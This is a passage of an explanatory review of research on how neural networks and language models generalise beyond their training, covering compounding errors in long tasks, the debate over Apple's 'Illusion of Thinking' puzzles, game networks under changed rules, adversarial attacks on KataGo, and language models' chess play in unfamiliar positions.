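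*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem in GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, using multiplication, a logic puzzle and an optimisation problem. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the school method takes 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25, plus carrying and adding, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. The paper also derives how errors build up as a task needs more sequential or parallel steps.

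Dziri and colleagues also looked for surface patterns in the models' multiplication. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without being able to multiply. Partly correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a model is following the whole procedure. The models they tested are several generations old, so their scores are not a reliable guide to how current models perform.

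The formula pⁿ assumes that p stays the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

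Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rose as the task went on, partly because the conversation got longer and partly because models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained some. They showed the second effect by deliberately inserting wrong totals. It probably occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, and a text full of errors usually continues with more errors. Making the models larger did not remove this effect.

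When models wrote out their reasoning, earlier mistakes no longer threw them off, and they could complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed at even four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Besides compounding errors, a model may fail on longer inputs because it has learned a procedure that stops working beyond a certain length. For example, a network trained to add numbers of up to ten digits could have learned a separate routine for each position, leaving it with no routine for the eleventh.

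*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict when a transformer trained on short examples will also solve longer ones. It uses RASP-L, a small programming language whose programs work on sequences of any length and use only operations that a transformer can easily learn. The paper conjectures that the transformer will probably succeed on longer examples if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The proposed reason is that such a program is simpler than a patchwork of rules that works only up to the training length, so training is more likely to find it.

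The predictions matched a range of experiments. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers can extend tasks such as counting, sorting and finding the most common item to longer inputs. They do not extend ordinary addition well, or parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to improve training, and got transformers trained from scratch to extend both of these tasks to much longer inputs.

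*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether having a short program makes a task easy to learn. A large transformer initially mixes many computations chaotically, so it may never find the short program. The paper suggests that parity may be easier to learn, because a transformer that mostly ignores positions will roughly average its inputs in the first layer, and the number of 1s can be worked out from that average.

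Transformers struggle with problems longer than those in their training data partly because an ordinary transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. The looped transformers in the 2024 paper repeat the same layers more times for longer problems, and they handled longer inputs better than the alternatives they were compared with. Written reasoning has a similar effect because the model runs through its layers again for each step it writes.

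### Can written reasoning get around these limits?

Written reasoning lets models solve some problems they otherwise could not. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested models on 300 pencil-and-paper logic puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many at its highest reasoning setting as with reasoning switched off, even though 35% of requests at the highest setting failed before returning an answer. The best models solved 27% of the puzzles when asked directly. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none.

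But a model also learns to reason in writing from examples, so this skill might fail outside its training data too. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled everything the models saw. The researchers then changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the question. The models' reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues called "a brittle mirage", broke down once the changes went beyond the training distribution.

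Zhao and colleagues' results are good evidence of what happens outside the training distribution, but they don't establish where that distribution ends for a model like GPT-5. Leading models have been trained to reason on a very wide range of tasks, lengths and formats, so a change that was completely new to Zhao and colleagues' models might be common in their training data.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

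The best-known test of written reasoning in large models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It used puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules, and a program checked every move. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

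Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write out their reasoning with versions that don't. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, but reasoning helped on medium-sized ones. Both kinds scored zero on large puzzles, and in the Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

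Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* and credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen had intended the paper as satire, according to a post quoted by Kellogg (2025), but it went viral, and some of its objections were serious.

One objection was that models stop because the answer is too long to write out. Some models wrote that the pattern continues but that they would stop there to keep the answer short. But by Lawsen's own estimate, the 64,000 tokens (word fragments) available were enough for 12 or 13 disks, so the limit itself can't explain a collapse at eight. Shojaee and colleagues added that with eight disks, the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255. A model that had only cut its answer short would have made correct moves until it stopped.

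Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are standard and probably in the training data. Both points seem right. The models can produce the method, perhaps from memory, but can't reliably carry it out step by step. Sinha and colleagues also interpret the results as failures to execute a plan rather than failures to reason.

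The most damaging objection concerned another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues originally included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve, and counted the models' answers as failures. They later removed those cases and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

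Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of the puzzle. With a boat for four, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. But four seats make the puzzle easy, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of trips work. So the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

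Familiarity with a puzzle may also matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models saw few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs in training because such examples are rare on the web. This explanation fits the other evidence on shortcuts and new combinations, but nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check it.

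### Does a sudden collapse mean that a model isn't reasoning?

Newer models show a similar pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and the Rubik's Cube. The models, which included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, did well on easy versions, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%. Utsho and colleagues argue that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so the sudden drop suggests that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb.

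That inference is premature, because even a constant error rate per move would make the share of puzzles solved fall steeply as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.73% of its moves right, with no other weakness, would solve 92% of five-disk puzzles, 50% of eight-disk puzzles and 6% of ten-disk puzzles.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the Apple results either. If the first mistake with eight disks comes at around move 40, the model makes about one error every 40 moves. At that rate it would solve fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. The models must therefore make more errors per move when the puzzle is larger.

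Splitting the puzzle into smaller pieces does not automatically fix this. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the current position, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together in a dialogue did worse, often making legal moves that shifted disks back and forth without making progress.

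Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each call to the language model produced just one move. The system asked the same question repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and it threw out answers whose format suggested that something had gone wrong. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

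1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong move is about 1 in 96 million. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about 99%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. Fairly small models that didn't write out their reasoning were good enough for this.

The method works only if someone divides the task into steps beforehand and the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Voting can correct random slips, but if a model has learned a shortcut, most of its votes will go to the same wrong answer. The result shows that compounding errors are an engineering problem with a known solution, but the method doesn't help a model that has learned the wrong rule or can't find a plan.

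Running code is another way to avoid slips. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained state-space models, an alternative to transformers, to use an external memory. The models could then follow chains of 1,000 logical operations, much longer than those in training. They improved less on the Tower of Hanoi, where the length of the answer grows exponentially.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested two much newer models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, on a task designed to be unlike anything in their training data. The model must reconstruct a random formula one term at a time. Each term is true if three particular digits out of twelve are all 1. Further digits switch terms on and off, and the formula outputs 1 if an odd number of the active terms are true. At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and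 must pick the next term from 220 possibilities. It first has to cancel out the effect of the known terms.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the last row were server errors. The formulas are random at every size, so a formula with 15 known terms is just as unfamiliar as one with 127, and the models did well on the shorter ones. Longer formulas do require more exact calculation. With 127 known terms, about half are active in each example, so using all 32 examples takes around 2,000 small checks. Koplow and colleagues nevertheless describe the results without tools as a collapse of out-of-distribution reasoning.

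The benefit came from running the code as well as writing it. Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models solve one step with code, then turned off code execution for the next step but left the working program in view. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of random guessing, and extra chances to revise the answer did not help.

Shojaee and colleagues would object that tools hide the ability they want to measure. They compare this to a student using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The objection is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can recall a famous program that solves it. It is much less convincing for Koplow and colleagues' formulas, because the researchers had invented the puzzle and the models had to work out what to compute.

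## What happens to a game-playing network when the game changes?

The puzzles in the previous section grew longer, but their rules stayed the same. In a game, we can easily change the rules too. As we saw earlier, a network whose only input is the board cannot respond to such a change.

The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues, for example, receives only the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, which castling and en passant moves are available, and two move counts. It always plays the move it assigns the highest probability to, so the same input produces the same move whatever game the players have agreed on.

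This limits how well such a network can do in two games. Suppose that in a share d of positions, no move is right under both sets of rules. In each of those positions, the network's move must be wrong in at least one of the games, so

accuracy in game A + accuracy in game B ≤ 2 − d

If 60% of positions have no move that is right in both games, a network that finds a right move in 95% of positions in the old game can get at most 45% of the same positions right in the new one. A bigger network or more training on the old game won't raise that limit. But the limit hardly matters if the two games mostly reward the same moves, so a good score after a rule change may only mean that the change was minor. The argument doesn't apply to a network that receives the rules as part of its input.

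The network lacks information it needs even in standard chess. A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network's input contains no earlier positions, so it can't avoid repeating one. When Mészáros and colleagues let people and other programs play against it on the chess site Lichess, 41% of its very fast games of standard chess ended in draws.

### Giving the rules to a search

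AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, avoids part of the problem by combining a network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Ordinary software containing the rules works out which moves are legal, plays them on a simulated board and detects when a game is over. The search uses this software to explore many lines of play, concentrating on those the network rates highly, then plays the move it explored most.

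If a programmer changes the rules in the game software, the program still plays only legal moves, and it can find a new kind of win if the win is few enough moves away for its search to reach. But the network that chooses which lines of play to explore, and evaluates the unfinished ones, was trained on the old game.

Researchers usually train a new network for each game. In 2020, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, used AlphaZero to explore nine variants of chess, including one without castling and one in which players may capture their own pieces. They trained it from scratch on each variant. Their work is good evidence that one training method suits many sets of rules, but it doesn't show whether a network trained under one set can play under another.

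### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros and colleagues tested their network without retraining it. It had 270 million weights and had learned to copy the best moves of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search. The network itself does no search, and nothing prevents it from outputting an illegal move. The table shows how often its move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's top move.

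| Positions | Legal | Same as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, familiar kinds of board | 100% | 70.5% |
| Other familiar positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
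| Boards crowded with knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

"Same-coloured bishops" means that one player has two bishops on squares of the same colour, which can only happen after a pawn becomes a bishop. The shuffled positions come from Chess960, a variant that rearranges the pieces behind the pawns. The knight boards are the strangest, with 3 to 15 white knights and up to four white rooks against a lone black king.

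The network was clearly better at finding legal moves than good ones. This makes sense, because a knight moves the same way on every board, which the network had practised on hundreds of millions of positions, while whether a knight move is good depends on all the other pieces. The network made only four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles, and these also involved several pieces at once. In each, it tried to move a pinned piece, one that has to stay put because it shields its own king. The network usually handled pinned pieces correctly, since 342 of the positions contained one.

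The low figures for move quality make the network look weaker than it is. Matching Stockfish's first choice is a harsh test when several moves are about equally good, and on the knight boards White is so far ahead that many moves probably win. The puzzles are a fairer test because any move but the right one makes the player's position much worse. The network solved 58.8% of the familiar puzzles from start to finish and only slightly fewer of the unusual ones, 54.7%. But those unusual boards came from real games and were probably not very strange apart from the extra piece or the bishops.

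In the shuffled starting positions, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. There are at most 20 legal first moves, and only about 12 if we leave out the one-square pawn moves that both programs rarely play. A random choice from those 12 would be in the top ten about 83% of the time. The network's choices suggest that it was repeating standard opening moves. It pushed the queen's pawn or the pawn next to it two squares in 695 of the 959 positions, while Stockfish did so in only 267.

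### Whole games under changed conditions

Mészáros and colleagues also held a tournament for each of three games. The network played 100 games against Stockfish at each of the five lowest of Stockfish's 21 skill levels.

| Game | Network's place out of six | Points won | Legal moves | Lichess players rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 61% | 99.9% | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36% | 99.4% | 42.9% |
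| Horde | 6th | 15% | 96.0% | 8.4% |

Chess960 shuffles the pieces' starting positions but keeps the same rules and goal, yet the network fell behind two engines it had beaten in the standard tournament. Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in both games, so the shuffle has little effect on its play. The network's strength dropped much less on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and so get weaker too. That is plausible, but the two sets of Lichess games are hard to compare, because the network's opponents were human in 57% of the Chess960 games and only 14% of the very fast standard games, and its Chess960 opponents had much higher ratings.

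In Horde, a chess variant where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network made legal moves about 96% of the time but lost most of its games.

The network won 31 of its 250 Horde games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 for Black, but its table of results shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues take the better result as Black to mean that the network copes better with a new goal than with a board full of pawns. These numbers only weakly support that conclusion, because Black won about 58% of all the games in the tournament and may have the easier side. Black's new goal is also to capture all of White's pieces, and capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess.

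Stockfish cannot play Horde either, because its goal is fixed as checkmate. The tournament used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants. A conventional engine doesn't adapt to a new goal by itself, but a programmer can write the new goal into it, which nobody can do with a network whose goal is implicit in millions of weights.

### Reversing the goal of Hex

The board game Hex allows a cleaner test of a changed goal, because the board and pieces can stay the same. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. In Misère Hex, the first to connect them loses.

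In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues trained small AlphaZero-style networks on many board games for 20 hours each. They then moved each network to a related game and played it against a network trained for 20 hours on the new game. Both sides used a search that had the correct rules. Afterwards, they trained the transferred network on the new game for 20 hours and repeated the match. The table shows some of the results.

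| Trained on | Moved to | Games won at once | Games won after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Hex, 19 × 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19 × 19 | Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 45% |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 98% |
| Hex, 19 × 19 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 3% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 0% | 0% |

The network trained on Hex lost all 300 of its games of Misère Hex on the same board, even though its search used the reversed rule. The search scored finished games correctly, but it examined only 800 lines per move on a 121-cell board. Early in a game, it therefore probably relied on the network's estimates of who was winning, which the network had learned from a game with the opposite goal.

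After retraining, the same network won 98% of its games. Its opponent had also trained for 20 hours on Misère Hex, so the advantage must have come from the earlier training on ordinary Hex, unless the opponent's training run went badly. Presumably the network had learned which groups of stones are likely to connect, which is useful whether the goal is to make a connection or avoid one. So a network can have knowledge that is useful for a new goal and still play hopelessly until it is trained for that goal.

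The 100% for larger boards in the first row is partly due to weak opposition. Games on a 19 by 19 board take longer to simulate, so a network trained on that board gets less training in 20 hours. Soemers and colleagues' networks are convolutional, so the patterns they learn on one board size also apply on another, and a network trained on a small board may have learned those patterns better. The same explanation probably applies to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and its smaller version, minishogi.

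When the games differed more, win rates before retraining were usually close to zero. Earlier training could even do harm, as with a network trained on Diagonal Hex, where stones connect only along diagonals. After 20 hours of retraining on ordinary Hex, it still won no games. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may be too different, or that the network's estimates were skewed because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

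### Breakout with a raised paddle

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested a network that had learned the game by A3C, then a leading trial-and-error learning method. They raised the paddle by a few pixels and changed nothing else. A person would barely notice the change, but the network averaged only 0.6 points per game, with huge variation between games. A version that also received labels for the ball, bricks, walls and parts of the paddle averaged 11.1.

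Critics of neural networks often cite this result, but Kansky and colleagues did not report how well these networks scored on the unaltered game, so we can't tell how much of the poor score came from moving the paddle. The networks had also trained on only 200,000 frames, which is very little for this kind of learning.

The researchers ran the comparison to demonstrate their own system, the Schema Network, which learns small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a paddle, and uses them to plan its moves. It averaged 36 points on the standard game and 41 with the raised paddle. It also did much better than the A3C networks when the researchers put a wall in the middle of the screen or replaced the bricks with a group that kept reappearing elsewhere. The learned rules still held because the ball still bounced the same way.

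That supports the idea that a model of how a game works transfers better than a set of habits for playing it. But the Schema Network's design helped it a lot, because it was built for exactly the kind of structure that the altered games shared. It also received a list of objects instead of having to find them in the picture, and it could handle only a simplified world without chance events.

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, found considerably more transfer. They used 72 versions of Breakout, Space Invaders and Freeway included on the original Atari cartridges, so they could not pick changes that would make networks look good or bad. They trained networks on the basic version of each game for 200 million steps, a thousand times the number of frames in the earlier study. They tested these networks on the other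 versions and compared their scores with those of networks trained on each of those versions.

Breakout had the most transfer of the three games. Its versions include a narrower paddle, invisible bricks and a ball that ploughs through the wall instead of bouncing off it. In most versions, the network trained on the basic game scored lower than a specialist network trained on that version. It beat the specialists in some timed versions, partly because those specialists did poorly.

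Small changes could still have large effects. In Space Invaders, widening the player's cannon had one of the largest, and the effect of combining changes often could not be predicted from their separate effects. Training the network for another 10 million steps on the new version usually clearly improved its play, and usually gave a better result than training a new network for the same number of steps.

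The later study doesn't overturn the 2017 result, because none of the Atari versions raises the paddle and the two studies used different learning methods. But it makes the 2017 result hard to use as proof that game-playing networks always break when a few pixels move. How much they transfer depends on the change, and probably also on how much training they had.

### Go programs and strange opponents

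An opponent can also change a game without changing its rules or pieces, by steering it into positions that rarely came up in training. The best-known case is KataGo, a free Go program that was far stronger than any human in normal play when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it had little experience of opponents who play very differently.

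Wang and colleagues trained a second network only to beat KataGo. It could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it played by the normal rules. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it.

*Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and often that estimate drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring.

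More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it simulated ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The trick worked against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

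In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its practice games. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo by using a slightly different version of the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on newer versions of KataGo and tried two others. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, because some people suspected convolutional networks rely too much on local information to evaluate the safety of large rings. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. "Visits" means the number of positions the defending program's search examined per move.

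| Defending program | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used some form of ring. The repairs made attacks harder. Against the December 2023 network, for example, the attacker's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. But each defender handled the rings it had practised on much better than rings of a slightly different shape. Human players see only minor differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend against.

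Since the transformer had the same weakness, convolution can't be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. This fits earlier results on Othello and taxi routes, where networks trained on more varied examples handled detours much better.

They also found a trick that exploits Go's rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker sets up a situation in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. It still lost 91% of games to this attack when searching 512 positions per move. So including a rule in a network's input does not guarantee that the network will take it into account a few moves ahead.

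More training might still fix these problems. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack took little computing power, and that in the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. A faster way to generate varied attacks might therefore produce a much sturdier program. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on a later one, so it is not known whether the versions in use in 2026 can still be beaten this way.

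## Do language models apply the rules of chess in unfamiliar positions?

A language model can read about a rule change, unlike a network that receives only the board, so we can test whether it follows the new rules. We can also keep the rules the same and test whether it follows them in unfamiliar positions.

### Swapping the knights and bishops

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues ran an early test of the first kind on GPT-4 and three other models. They told the models that the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, then asked whether a four-move opening was legal. For example, many ordinary games begin with a knight moving to f3, but after the swap no knight can get there in one move. Half of the 400 openings were legal only in ordinary chess and half only after the swap, so guessing would score 50%.

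When told to think step by step, GPT-4 correctly judged whether an opening was legal 87.8% of the time in ordinary chess, but only 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. The other models scored about 60% or less even in ordinary chess, so we can learn little from their results. GPT-4 had understood the instruction, because it always gave the right squares when asked where the knights and bishops started. It also can't have ignored the swap. Each opening was legal in exactly one of the two games, so GPT-4 would have scored about 12% if it had kept judging by the ordinary starting position.

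GPT-4 had similar trouble with other altered tasks. It added two-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time in base 10 but 39% of the time in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base 9 score rose to 88%, so it could do most of these sums with help. Wu and colleagues concluded that models combine reasoning with recitation.

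These scores are old, from a model released in March 2023. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the chess test on reasoning models, and the closest results are mixed. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models trained by reinforcement learning scored much lower when questions contradicted familiar facts. The model with 3 billion weights dropped from 64% to 36%, and the one with 7 billion dropped from 75% to 41%. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on counting the pieces in pictures of altered starting positions. The three reasoning models, including o3, scored above 26%, and the two without reasoning scored below 10%. However, a model can fail that test because it sees the picture poorly.

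### Random boards, same rules

Pleiss and colleagues kept the rules of chess unchanged and tested models on 500 positions from each of the three classes described earlier: familiar, near (reached by random moves) and far (randomly scattered pieces). The models received each position as a line of text, with a letter for each piece and a number for each run of empty squares, and had to name the best move without using tools.

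The researchers measured the quality of a move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Stockfish evaluated the position before and after the move, and the loss was

loss = evaluation before − evaluation after

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1,000. A loss below 10 means that the move was about as good as Stockfish's own choice, while a loss of 300 is like giving away a knight. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

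| Model | Legal moves: familiar | Near | Far | Average loss: familiar | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 99.8% | 91.8% | 48.4% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
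| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 97.8% | 83.0% | 28.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

(Each model wrote its move in two notations. The GPT rows use one and the last two rows the other, so small differences between them mean little.)

Every model did worse on near positions than on familiar ones, and worse still on far ones. In far positions, even the legal moves chosen by the GPT models with little or no reasoning were no better than random legal moves. In familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random ones.

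Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models depend on patterns from familiar positions, that progress on unfamiliar ones is slowing, and that written reasoning mainly amplifies what the models have memorised. The first conclusion is well supported for models that answer almost immediately, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker.

On far positions, GPT-5's average loss with moderate reasoning was 66% lower than GPT-4o's, and its share of illegal moves was 12% instead of 68%. Progress looks slow only if we leave out written reasoning, which was probably the most important difference between the two models. The claim that progress is slowing is based on GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, where the average loss was 6% lower than GPT-4o's, after a 9% fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

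The claim about reasoning depends on how much each extra token helped. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position, 11,800 on a near one and 17,000 on a far one. Its average loss was 77%, 85% and 65% lower, respectively, than with minimal reasoning. The reductions per thousand tokens were 22.5%, 7.2% and 3.8%, so each token seems to help less as positions become less familiar.

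This measure is flawed because a loss can't fall by more than 100%, so any position that takes a lot of thought gets a low score. Perfect play in the far positions would have scored only 5.9. In centipawns, 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by about 12 in familiar positions and 32 in far ones. That comparison isn't entirely fair either, because there was much more loss to reduce in the far positions.

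### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

The far positions may also be harder. Scattered pieces often attack each other and leave the kings exposed, so a careless move can do a lot of damage. Lc0, a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with search, lost about 4 centipawns per move in its best class of positions and 54 in its worst, 14 times as many. GPT-5's average loss was 16 times higher in far positions than in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and 25 times higher with moderate reasoning. Difficulty could therefore explain much of the drop in GPT-5's move quality.

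Lc0 is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it learned by playing against itself, so it had probably never trained on boards like these either. Pleiss and colleagues accept that their results on move quality can't separate the effects of novelty from those of difficulty.

The rise in illegal moves is stronger evidence. The rules are the same in every position, so a model with a reliable method for checking legality should be able to use it on any board. Lc0 made no illegal moves, but we can learn little from that because its search software contains the rules.

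However, the player to move was in check in 54% of far positions, compared with only 3.4% of near ones and 0.4% of familiar ones. A player in check has to deal with the attack at once, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. Depending on the model, positions with the player in check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves in the far class.

Checks explain nearly all of the illegal moves that GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made in the far positions. It made an illegal move in 21.9% of the far positions where it was in check, but in only 0.9% of the others, or about two out of 230. Checks are common in ordinary chess too, and the same model made a legal move in all 17 near positions where it was in check. If its true failure rate there had also been 21.9%, it would have had about a 1.5% chance of getting all 17 right. The strange boards therefore seem to have made checks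 harder to handle, perhaps partly because scattered pieces give check in more awkward ways.

Models with little or no reasoning also had trouble when they were not in check. In such positions, the share of GPT-4o's moves that were illegal rose from 33% in the near class to 52% in the far class.

The required answer format probably made these models look worse. It put the move before a short explanation, so a model on the lowest setting had to choose a move before writing anything else. Claude often ignored this and started reasoning in text, and in 200 of the 500 far positions it reached the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens. Excluding those answers lowers its share of illegal moves in far positions from 72% to 54%, which is still very high.

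We also don't know how people would do on these positions, because Pleiss and colleagues did not test any. They cite an experiment in which chess players made errors less than 1% of the time even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. But that experiment used a much simpler task and changed how the pieces looked, not how they were arranged. People given enough time would probably make few illegal moves on a board with scattered pieces, though they might make more if they had to read the position from a line of text.

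### Whole games and newer models

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models in whole games against an opponent that moved at random. Random moves quickly produce positions that good players would never reach, so these games also test models in unfamiliar positions. The models could retrieve the current board and a list of legal moves.

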